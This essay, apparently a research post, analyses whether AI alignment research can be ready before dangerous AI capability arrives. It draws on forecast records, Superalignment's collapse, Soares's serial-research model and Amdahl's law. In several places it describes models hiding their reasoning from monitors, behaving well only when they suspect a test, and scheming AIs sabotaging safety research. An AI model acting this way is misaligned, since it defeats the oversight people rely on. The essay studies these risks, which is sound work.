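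The AI 2027 scenario has that speed-up happening five months later. Counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025, AI got there in about 19 months instead of 24, a slip factor of 0.8. AI 2027 looked about 50% too fast in February and somewhat slow in November, although the two checks measured different things.

The November revision changed a forecast, and the new forecast's slip factor is unknown because nobody has yet built a superhuman AI researcher. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other forecasters can't rework the estimate from the same data. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but nearly all of them extend recent trends, and those would all be wrong in the same direction if the recent acceleration turned out to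 be temporary.

Kokotajlo's record includes a small test of Hofstadter's law. He had found 2025 plausible for the remote-jobs milestone, but the year passed without it. He also doubled the wait to get a date of 2027, which is still open. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### OpenAI's research intern

Like the thesis students, a developer that sets a date for its own product is predicting when it will finish its own work. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

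OpenAI met the first date, for the intern, so the slip factor is about 1. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 6, defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People were still closely involved. In the six months before the announcement, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI kept its 2028 date for the automated researcher.

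Altman had set the goal less than a year in advance, when OpenAI could already see how quickly its systems were improving. The 2028 goal is a better test of long-range planning, because a system that chooses its own research directions is further from what existed when he set it.

### The four-year plan for superalignment

OpenAI also once had a deadline for alignment. In July 2023 it formed a team called Superalignment to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July, to be used over the four years.

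In May 2024, after the team had existed for ten months, both leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and moved the rest to other teams. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who agreed that it had never received anything close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the end.

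The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power, according to one source. Leike wrote after resigning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

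This is a poor test of whether people underestimate how hard alignment is. OpenAI stopped the project about a fifth of the way through its schedule, after giving it much less than planned. Nobody can say whether 25 people with the full 20% would have finished in four years, later or never. The planning fallacy concerns honest estimates that turn out too short, but even a careful estimate will be wrong if managers withdraw the resources it depends on.

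The reason makes little difference to the readiness date, though, because a canceled project is no more useful than a late one. Any record of how safety plans turn out should include cancellations, or it will have the same flaw as the thesis students' average, which left out those who hadn't finished.

In June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce success by the original deadline (*Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*). The question requires an announcement from OpenAI, which no longer has the team, so the 1% reflects the loss of the team as well as the difficulty of the problem.

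Under its two long-range dates, OpenAI would have finished the alignment work in July 2027, eight months before the automated researcher was due. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI kept the date for the researcher but gave none for alignment. It wrote that it could not assume that "progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

### Two safety goals at Anthropic

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Interpretability should be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, the deadline is weeks away.

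The company's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes.

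This isn't clearly a retreat from Amodei's target, because a method can detect most problems without explaining everything a model does, and the team's new priorities are closer to detection than its old ones were. But Lindsey also said the problem was growing. Models increasingly think without writing their reasoning down, so people who read their output may catch less than they used to.

Anthropic finished another safety goal early. On February 19, 2026, it set a deadline of January 1, 2027 for building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives October 6, 2026 as the completion date. The work took about 230 of the 316 days allowed, a slip factor of 0.7.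 Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in the goal, because it was a research problem and progress was hard to predict.

The jailbreak goal was much narrower than Superalignment's or Amodei's. It covered one kind of safeguard, against chemical and biological weapons, and the team could use the comparison with the bug bounty to tell when the goal had been met.

### What a handful of cases can show

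The table lists the dated cases. The first two come from outsiders, and the rest are developers' promises about their own work.

| Forecast or promise | Made | Due | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of 27 hours, if the old trend had continued | March 2025 | Early 2028 | November 2026 | 0.6 |
| AI 2027's measurable predictions for 2025 | April 2025 | During 2025 | 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | 1.3 to 1.5 |
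| OpenAI's research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | On time | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open | – |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024 | None |
| Anthropic's interpretability target | April 2025 | 2027 | Open | – |
| Anthropic's jailbreak-finding method | February 2026 | January 2027 | October 2026 | 0.7 |

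Only two of the safety promises have known outcomes, and one of them succeeded. Even if they were a random sample of safety promises, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 99%. The sample isn't random, because people remember Superalignment for its very public collapse.

There are more capability forecasts, but they are less independent than they look. The four surprises in the 2022 tournament all came from rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. That improvement also helps explain why the old time-horizon trend was too slow.

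The record of dated forecasts and promises shows that AI capabilities don't always arrive later than people expect. It includes too few cases to show whether safety work usually slips by more or less than capability work. The multipliers of 1.5 or 2 that people apply to safety schedules come from data on students, buildings and software projects, because there is no such figure yet for alignment research.

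### Is alignment ahead of expectations?

Because there are so few dated promises, researchers' changes of mind are another source of evidence. Some became much more optimistic in the winter of 2025–26. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress.

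They had concrete reasons. In 2019, prominent AI researchers were still debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. Language models then learned a good deal about those values from their training text. Greenblatt said that basic methods for using AI to help supervise other AI had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

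Other researchers replied that all this success has come with systems that people can still check. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, thinks the crucial problem is supervising systems smarter than people, and nobody has yet tried current methods on that problem. Despite his good news, Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

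By the end of 2026, there was more evidence on the pessimists' side. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts, so the problem affects current models as well as future ones. Lifland and colleagues now expected a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, and wrote that companies were not on track to align one.

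Part of the optimists' case also depends on having enough time. Garriga-Alonso argued that developers can fail at alignment repeatedly and learn from each failure, because progress is smooth and no single model gains a decisive advantage. If AI progress at a leading company is now twice as fast as it used to be, developers have about half as much time to learn from each failure before models become substantially more capable, which may be too little even if progress stays smooth.

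Both sides can be right about what they have seen, because alignment can be ahead of expectations for today's systems and still behind what the next level will require. The good news moves the readiness date earlier for today's systems, but the capability date that worries Hubinger and Greenblatt is for later systems that are harder to align.

### Work without a finish line

Alignment has no milestone as easy to recognize as an olympiad gold medal, partly because people disagree about how safe is safe enough. Dalrymple's 5% was a large improvement on his earlier estimate, but it is still a one-in-twenty chance of extinction. According to Transformer, AI professor Stuart Russell has said that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Two researchers could therefore agree on every experimental result but still disagree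 by decades about when alignment will be ready.

The requirement also changes as models change. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. A team that had finished a monitoring method for the older models might have to revise it for the newer ones, which would make a completion date hard to meet.

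No one knows how much work is left, either. The Alignment Forum essay that guessed alignment was 10% to 20% done compared it with other fields by person-years of effort. It estimated that alignment research had taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 over two centuries for steam-engine safety and about 3.5 million for the Apollo program and the rocketry before it. The author concluded that alignment was probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than reaching the Moon.

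Those figures are very rough. The author got them by asking chatbots, and one chatbot's range for the work done so far was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, while another's was 12,000 to 26,000. If the widest range represents 10% to 20% of the total, alignment needs somewhere between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. The top of that range is 15 times the bottom, a far larger ratio than any slip factor measured in the thesis experiment.

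Person-years may also be the wrong unit. The essay contrasts engineering projects with problems such as P versus NP, an open question in computer science, where progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet. If alignment is partly like that, doubling the number of researchers might not produce the idea any sooner, and the percentage completed would mean very little.

The argument that safety schedules deserve the same correction as AGI forecasts is hard to apply to alignment research. Laws and technical standards usually have official dates, which legislators and standards bodies often miss, but most alignment research has no forecast duration to multiply. Very few of the people at the London meeting had ever worked out a date for solving alignment. Without one, people can easily assume that the work will be ready by the time AGI arrives. If they later move their AGI forecast from 2030 to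 2035, their assumed readiness date moves with it, although nobody has estimated how long the work will take.

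## What alignment research has to wait for

A forecaster who moves the AGI date later sometimes has good reason to move the safety date later too. Some alignment research needs capable AI systems to study, so it starts later if those systems arrive later. Other research takes years of thought, however many people are hired, and a delay in AGI gives that work more time. How much a delay helps depends on which kind of work finishes last.

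### Research that needs a capable model

One objection to Hepburn's plan was that alignment is much harder to study while models are small, so the pace of alignment research depends partly on when capable models arrive.

Anthropic's chief executive has since made the point more strongly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating, so slowing down to work on their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and now wants to slow down.

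On this view, the safety schedule has two parts:

Readiness date = date of the first adequate model + research lag

An adequate model is one capable enough for researchers to observe the problems that matter and test solutions. The *research lag* is the time from that model's arrival until working safeguards are in use.

Suppose an adequate model arrives in year 4, the safety research that depends on it takes three more years, and dangerous capability arrives in year 6. Safety is then ready in year 7, a year late. The table shows how different delays change this hypothetical schedule.

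| Schedule | Adequate model | Dangerous capability | Research lag | Safety ready | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Year 4 | Year 6 | 3 years | Year 7 | −1 |
| Both capability dates move back two years | Year 6 | Year 8 | 3 years | Year 9 | −1 |
| Both capability dates double | Year 8 | Year 12 | 3 years | Year 11 | 1 |
| Both capability dates and the lag double | Year 8 | Year 12 | 6 years | Year 14 | −2 |
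| Only dangerous capability moves back two years | Year 4 | Year 8 | 3 years | Year 7 | 1 |

The margin is the gap between the two capability dates minus the research lag. With a three-year lag and a two-year gap, safety research finishes a year late, and delaying both dates by two years doesn't change that. Stretching the schedule to years 8 and 12 widens the gap to four years, which is enough for a three-year lag but not a six-year one.

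Multiplying an AGI forecast by a slip factor lengthens the gap before AGI, but the research lag needs the same kind of correction. In this example, safety research finishes before AGI only if the AGI slip factor is more than 1.5 times the research slip factor.

A delay after the adequate model arrives counts in full, as the last row shows. This is one reason to save a delay for the end, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* (2026). He would prefer a worldwide pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to stop together for as long as their lead over others allows, which might be only a few months. He wants them to stop at the last possible moment because they could then do alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world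 can't agree on a pause.

### How capable is capable enough?

The models researchers need depend on the question they are studying. In an interpretability example from a LessWrong commenter, people can't make sense of the filters in small networks trained to read handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand the filters in much deeper networks trained on photographs. The more capable networks were easier to study for this question, and researchers have had adequate ones for about a decade.

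Other questions have to wait longer. Developers can't check whether they have shaped a tendency that a model has no way to express. If a model can write only a paragraph at a time, for example, they can't see how it would develop a character over a whole novel. Similarly, even if a chatbot gives sensible advice about running a business, that is weak evidence of how it would behave if it ran the business for a month, when it could tell the owners one plan and follow another.

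If, for illustration, reliable evidence about alignment requires models that can do a month of work (about 167 working hours), the wait may be short. If the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. But Lifland and colleagues also expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The first model suitable for these tests could therefore arrive at about the same time as the danger, leaving almost no time for the research.

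In the worst case, researchers can learn how to align a superintelligence only by studying one. The system they need to study then arrives at the same time as the system they need to align, so safety is late by however long the research takes, even if AI development is delayed or slowed. Developers would have to contain the system while they studied it, or rely on theory and what they had learned from weaker systems.

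Capable models also help only if researchers can see what is wrong with them. In another LessWrong exchange, one participant expected more time with powerful models to be useful because researchers could demonstrate alignment problems to skeptical colleagues and try solutions. The other replied that both depend on the important problems being visible. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may produce the same results as an aligned one.

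Views on the lag also differ widely. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) answered in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues don't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping with the research.

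Part of this disagreement is about how much risk reduction is enough, since a year could greatly reduce a large risk without making it small. But nobody has a schedule that would support either figure. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a September post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

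### Work that more people can't shorten

For research that waits on a capable model, the years before the model arrives are worth little. Nate Soares (2022), in *a note about differential technological development*, was worried about research for which those years are worth a great deal. Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on the theory of alignment. He offered a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

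- 900 person-years come in chunks of five years each, which different people can work on at the same time. It would take 180 people five years to finish them. More realistically, Soares wrote, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
- The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. The four can run side by side, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

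Forty people could do all of this in 25 years, with four doing one long chunk each and the other 36 doing five short chunks each. Forty thousand people would take just as long, because each long chunk takes 25 years and can't be split among them.

If AGI is 26 years away and the work starts today, alignment is ready with a year to spare. Suppose researchers make a discovery that completes all 900 of the divisible person-years at once, but also brings AGI two years closer. Soares called the loss of those two years "a death sentence", because AGI would then arrive in year 24, a year before the long chunks are finished.

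He was arguing against people who defend research that advances both capability and alignment on the grounds that it advances alignment more. In his model, they give up scarce calendar time to gain labor that was never the bottleneck.

Any delay to AGI adds its full length to the margin here, whenever it occurs, as long as the researchers keep working. A two-year delay would increase the margin from one year to three. But if the long chunks take just 5% longer than expected, they finish after AGI. If AGI and the research both take twice as long as planned, the margin grows only from one year to two. A forecaster who doubled the time to AGI but forgot to double the research time would expect a margin of 27 years.

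### Why would anything take 25 years?

Soares thinks it is hard to get something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, unless somebody withdraws for years to rework the basic concepts.

In Soares's reading of history, some fields have also had to wait for a new generation of researchers. Students learn a framework that is partly wrong, acquire enough technique to see the problem clearly, and are still young enough to invent a replacement. If alignment needs three such generations, five years won't be enough, however many talented people join once the danger is obvious. Soares considered even 25 years fairly fast.

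Taken literally, Soares's numbers imply that long chunks of research started in 2022 would finish in 2047, twenty years after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. But he presented the model as a simplification, and commenters on his post gave several reasons to think the long chunks might be shorter or unnecessary.

One person pointed out that theoretical work is unusually hard to do in parallel, while engineering is easy to divide among many people, as the rapid technological progress of wartime shows. Another replied that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but that once somebody did, a huge number of engineers could help in parallel. If that is right, a larger workforce speeds up only the engineering stage.

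Another commenter doubted that alignment requires a full theory. Practical methods might be good enough for AI at around the human level, and researchers could then improve them before each stronger generation was built, partly with help from the AI they had already aligned. The methods would have to stay ahead of AI capabilities, so developers would probably have to coordinate to hold back systems they didn't yet know how to align.

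A third commenter asked whether building AGI also requires long stretches of work that must be done in sequence. If it does, a researcher who speeds up only the parts of capability and alignment work that can be divided among people doesn't bring AGI any closer, so alignment loses no time for its own sequential work. The commenter guessed that Soares would see few such stretches in capability work. Recent forecasts fit that guess, since they predict a superhuman researcher by 2027, which leaves no room for another long wait.

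### Do alignment researchers stack?

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people with the vision to lead alignment research start new research directions when they enter the field. He saw no synergy between the research programs of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and he didn't think later arrivals had sped up either program. He thought good support staff might make a research leader twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

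He illustrated the problem with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study. The answer then comes 30 years after the first person started, no matter how many others join.

One commenter objected that this result depends on every approach taking exactly the same time. If the times vary at random, the field only has to wait for the fastest. The table shows the expected wait for the first success if each team works independently on its own approach and would take 30 years on average. The middle row is an added illustration.

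| How long one approach takes | 1 team | 4 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| At least 20 years, plus a random time averaging 10 | 30 years | 22.5 years | 21 years |
| A random time averaging 30 years, with no minimum | 30 years | 7.5 years | 3 years |

In the last row, the random times follow an exponential distribution, and ten separate teams do as well as ten whose work combines perfectly. But this distribution assumes that an unfinished project is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its twentieth, which is strange for research that builds on earlier steps. The middle row keeps the benefit of variety but adds a minimum time. With that minimum, ten teams save nine years, and no number of teams can save more than ten years.

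All three rows also assume that every approach eventually works. Several commenters thought that most approaches lead nowhere, and that the main reason to add people is to improve the chance that somebody picks a good direction. If twenty independent approaches each have a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Newcomers can also read about earlier dead ends and avoid them. So a field whose researchers don't stack can still gain a lot from growing, though much of the gain may be a better chance of finding an answer at all.

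One commenter was less hopeful about speed, estimating that new and intellectually demanding fields take 30 to 40 years to mature because a younger generation needs decades to develop serious criticisms of the founders' ideas. The commenter thought alignment was 10 to 15 years old and had at least 25 years to go, and knew of no field that had shortened the process.

### What an early delay is worth

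If AI takes longer to become capable, each extra year helps if alignment needs decades of thought, but the delay is largely wasted if alignment research has to wait for capable models. Most safety plans probably include both kinds of work, so they won't be ready until both the theory and the experiments are finished.

Suppose the theory needs ten years from today, an adequate model arrives in year 4, the experiments take three years after that, and dangerous capability arrives in year 9. The experiments finish in year 7 and the theory in year 10, so the safety work finishes a year late. If the model and dangerous capability both arrive two years later, the theory still finishes in year 10 but dangerous capability arrives in year 11, so the safety work finishes a year early. Another two years of delay adds only one more year of margin, because the experiments now finish last, in year 11. Further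 delay adds no margin, because the theory is no longer the bottleneck and the experiments are delayed as much as dangerous capability is.

Testing how models behave requires capable models, and many people can run tests at once. Soares put the theory of minds and goals at the other extreme because it needs the right concepts more than a large staff. His critics doubt that this work can get far without models. One compared alignment to safety research on nuclear fusion, which is inseparable from the work of getting fusion to run. How an AI will learn and what its architecture will be are still open questions, and a theorist who never tests an answer has no way to find the mistakes in it.

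Interpretability may face two constraints. Researchers need a capable model to study, and then they have to find a good way to describe what is inside it, which may take several discoveries that depend on one another. This work starts late and is hard to speed up, so its lag could stay long even with plenty of money and people.

The same critic considered what would happen if the fifth of capability researchers most worried about alignment left to work on it. The critic guessed that this would slow AI by 5% to 10%, and that the new alignment researchers would at first have nothing concrete to study. The capability researchers who stayed would be the least worried, so they might ignore warnings just as dangerous systems were getting close. On a 26-year timeline, the slowdown would add 1.3 to 2.6 years. In Soares's model, that would be a considerable gain, but the model leaves out the effect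 on the people who stay.

In every schedule described here, a delay would do at least as much good after the adequate model as before it, if a delay of the same length were available at either time. Soares worries that a late delay may not be available. He expects a handful of years at most after the first rudimentary AGI, because several groups will discover the same things, secrets will leak, and excited developers will persuade themselves it is fine to continue. The few months a leading company might hold back are also far too short for a long serial chunk of research, unless the theorists started decades earlier.

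### What would settle the question

History could help show how much research is serial. One commenter proposed listing important discoveries and looking at how people made them. The list would need to include failures, because people remember successes more readily. Another commenter recalled brilliant groups that had worked on a problem together and solved it. Someone replied with two counterexamples, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and a series of experimental aircraft and spacecraft that never produced a usable vehicle.

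The field's past predictions are a more direct test of how far theory can get without capable models. A commenter asked whether, before language models existed, anyone in alignment had predicted that they would make up facts and had proposed a remedy. A good record of such predictions would support early theoretical work, but if researchers mostly discovered problems after models displayed them, that would support waiting for the models.

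Researchers could also use each new model to test whether weaker models were adequate for alignment research. Before the release, they could write down which of their current methods they expect to keep working, then check. If methods developed on weaker models usually carry over, the weaker models were adequate. Jack Lindsey's report that Anthropic's alignment training often generalizes poorly is a bad sign, though it mainly concerns the same model in new situations. If methods keep failing on new generations, the research lag restarts with every release, and safety catches up only when the time between generations is longer than the lag.

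## Whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capability work

AI systems now do some of the work in both capability and safety research. If they sped up both equally, both would finish sooner but in the same order. The order can change if AI speeds up one more than the other, which depends largely on how much of the work in each AI can't speed up.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes this effect. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole runs

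1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose capability, alignment and governance each need six more years of work at human speed, and AI does its share of that work ten times faster. The shares in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Work | Share that AI speeds up (p) | Overall speed-up | Time needed | Time needed if AI's share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.9 | 5.3 times | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
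| Alignment | 0.6 | 2.2 times | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Governance | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 4.9 years | 4.8 years |

All three would finish together without AI, whereas with it each finishes sooner but governance finishes almost four years after capability. Faster AI wouldn't help much, as the last column shows. Alignment could have only about 2.5 years of human-speed work left, and governance about 1.4, if they were to finish at the same time as capability.

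If AI can do less of the safety work than of the capability work, overlooking the same amount of work in planning will also delay safety more. An overlooked year of work delays the schedule by about five weeks if AI can do it ten times faster, but by a full year if only people can do it.

All of this depends on the shares, and 0.9 may be much too high for capability.

### What holds capability research back

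Capability researchers need chips to run experiments, so AI progress speeds up less than the researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's model implies a factor of about eight. Anthropic's estimate comes to about 40, which the Redwood paper treats as doubtful.

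In Amdahl's formula, a factor of five corresponds to p = 0.63, eight to 0.57 and 40 to 0.51. If p is 0.63 for capability work, AI that is ten times faster shortens six years of it to 2.6, only slightly less than the 2.8 years for alignment. Most of capability's lead in the table therefore comes from assuming that a shortage of chips won't slow capability work.

One participant in the discussion of *AI 2027* gave a reason to expect larger speed-ups. A company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 mediocre researchers, who think and write code at a hundredth of the normal speed, would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. By the same reasoning, better and faster researchers might get much more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments and inventing more efficient algorithms.

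Newman, a critic of *AI 2027*, withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each of the scenario's milestones, because reaching them requires AI to be good at every activity that goes into improving models. A bottleneck in any of those activities would therefore delay the milestone itself. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe.

Work that AI doesn't automate limits how much it can speed up research. If coding takes half of researchers' time and every result also needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the number of results. Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of arithmetic to argue that Anthropic's researchers have gained much less than one might expect from the amount of code they produce, although some of his colleagues disagree. A company that writes far more code may just be testing more ideas and finding good ones about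 as often as before.

### A forecast for ten areas of research

In early 2026, a forecaster estimated the order in which AI would make ten areas of AI research ten times faster, so that one year would bring as much progress as ten years with existing tools. The forecaster thought the order would be roughly the same for any speed-up between 2 and 30 times.

Five of the areas were in safety and five in capability. Each got a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning that AI could speed the work up more easily. The scores combined the forecaster's own judgments, after about a week on the project, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. These are the averages for each group:

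| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback about success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Short of labor more than of computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
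| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The forecaster concluded that most capability areas would reach a tenfold speed-up before most safety areas. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest at 7.35. Alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04, because it depends on insight and progress is hard to judge. The highest-scoring safety areas were tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78), which is work on preventing an AI from causing harm even if it is misaligned. Both scored higher than pretraining improvements (5.37), because research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, needs so much computing power.

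These judgments are rough, but they show what drives the conclusion. Without the feedback factor, the two groups almost tie, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capability. Safety's main advantage is that it needs less computing power, but that factor's weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for safety to come out ahead.

One commenter objected that the AIs might not be scheming (secretly working against their developers). In that case alignment could keep pace with capability, so the commenter thought the forecast should have given real weight to both outcomes. The forecaster agreed in principle and halved the weight on sabotage, but found that removing the sabotage factor entirely didn't change the result.

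The same commenter also argued that long tasks would become a bigger problem for capability research. If an AI can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better may take a long time. Safety researchers already rely on short tests, because they could never run the natural test of whether an AI would take over, which is to give it enough power to do so and watch.

This objection conflicts with the argument that a chatbot's advice about a business is weak evidence of how it would run one for a month. If alignment researchers need to watch a model through long projects, their feedback will be slow too. The commenter's point applies better to AI control, where researchers can learn a lot from short simulated attacks. Another commenter added that control researchers benefit from many such attacks, even if most would fool only amateurs, so a mediocre AI could already help them.

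### More researchers than a field can use

AI could also give both fields an enormous number of extra researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argued that economists' usual models exaggerate what those researchers could do. The models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. But researchers can duplicate each other's work, as when two teams write the same paper.

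Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them run many tests at once. He calls such tools *parallelization technology*. In his model, research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them all work at the same time.

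He then considers what happens once AI can do all research and the number of AI researchers grows very quickly:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, progress keeps accelerating, as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
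- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

AI research has both kinds of bottleneck that Trammell describes. Training runs include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. He expects this to produce a large but one-time increase in the limit.

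Trammell's model is about technology in general, but it also applies to alignment. If a field employs 500 people and can use at most 2,000 researchers at once, a million AI researchers of ordinary ability will make it four times faster at best. A field that needs Soares's 25-year chunks of theory can use very few researchers at once. But alignment is a smaller field than capabilities, so it may have more room to grow before it reaches its limit.

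More copies of a model also don't necessarily bring more ideas. Trammell notes that today's copies share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the earlier illustration, ten teams found an answer sooner than one because their approaches differed. Ten copies with the same biases would lose much of that benefit. Trammell does expect developers to eventually make AI teams more varied.

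He suggests measuring the limit by giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and seeing when adding agents stops helping. Researchers could compare the two fields by running the same experiment on an alignment problem, but they would need a way to score the answers.

### People and institutions at their old speed

Some parts of the safety schedule don't depend on research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but that it won't speed everything up equally. They expect the largest gains where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

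MacAskill and Moorhouse see human decisions as a bottleneck that is especially hard to remove. If everything sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course in less time. But if only technology speeds up, people have less time to react to each development. If events came ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. They compare such an acceleration to a century of normal technological change with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

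Official procedures can have fixed waiting periods too. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may be one reason a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. AI could help officials read the evidence faster, but the notice period would stay the same unless somebody changed the rule. This is why governance has a much smaller share than alignment in the table, though its value of 0.2 is only a guess.

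By their criteria, alignment research should be one of the fields that gains most from AI. Alignment theory consists of reasoning, and experiments on AI models run on computers, so neither requires a particle collider or a clinical trial. If alignment still gains less than capability, the most likely reason is that people have trouble telling good alignment research from bad, which is also the reason behind the ten-area forecast.

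### What has sped up so far

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. Claude was already writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), but leading research is much harder than writing code.

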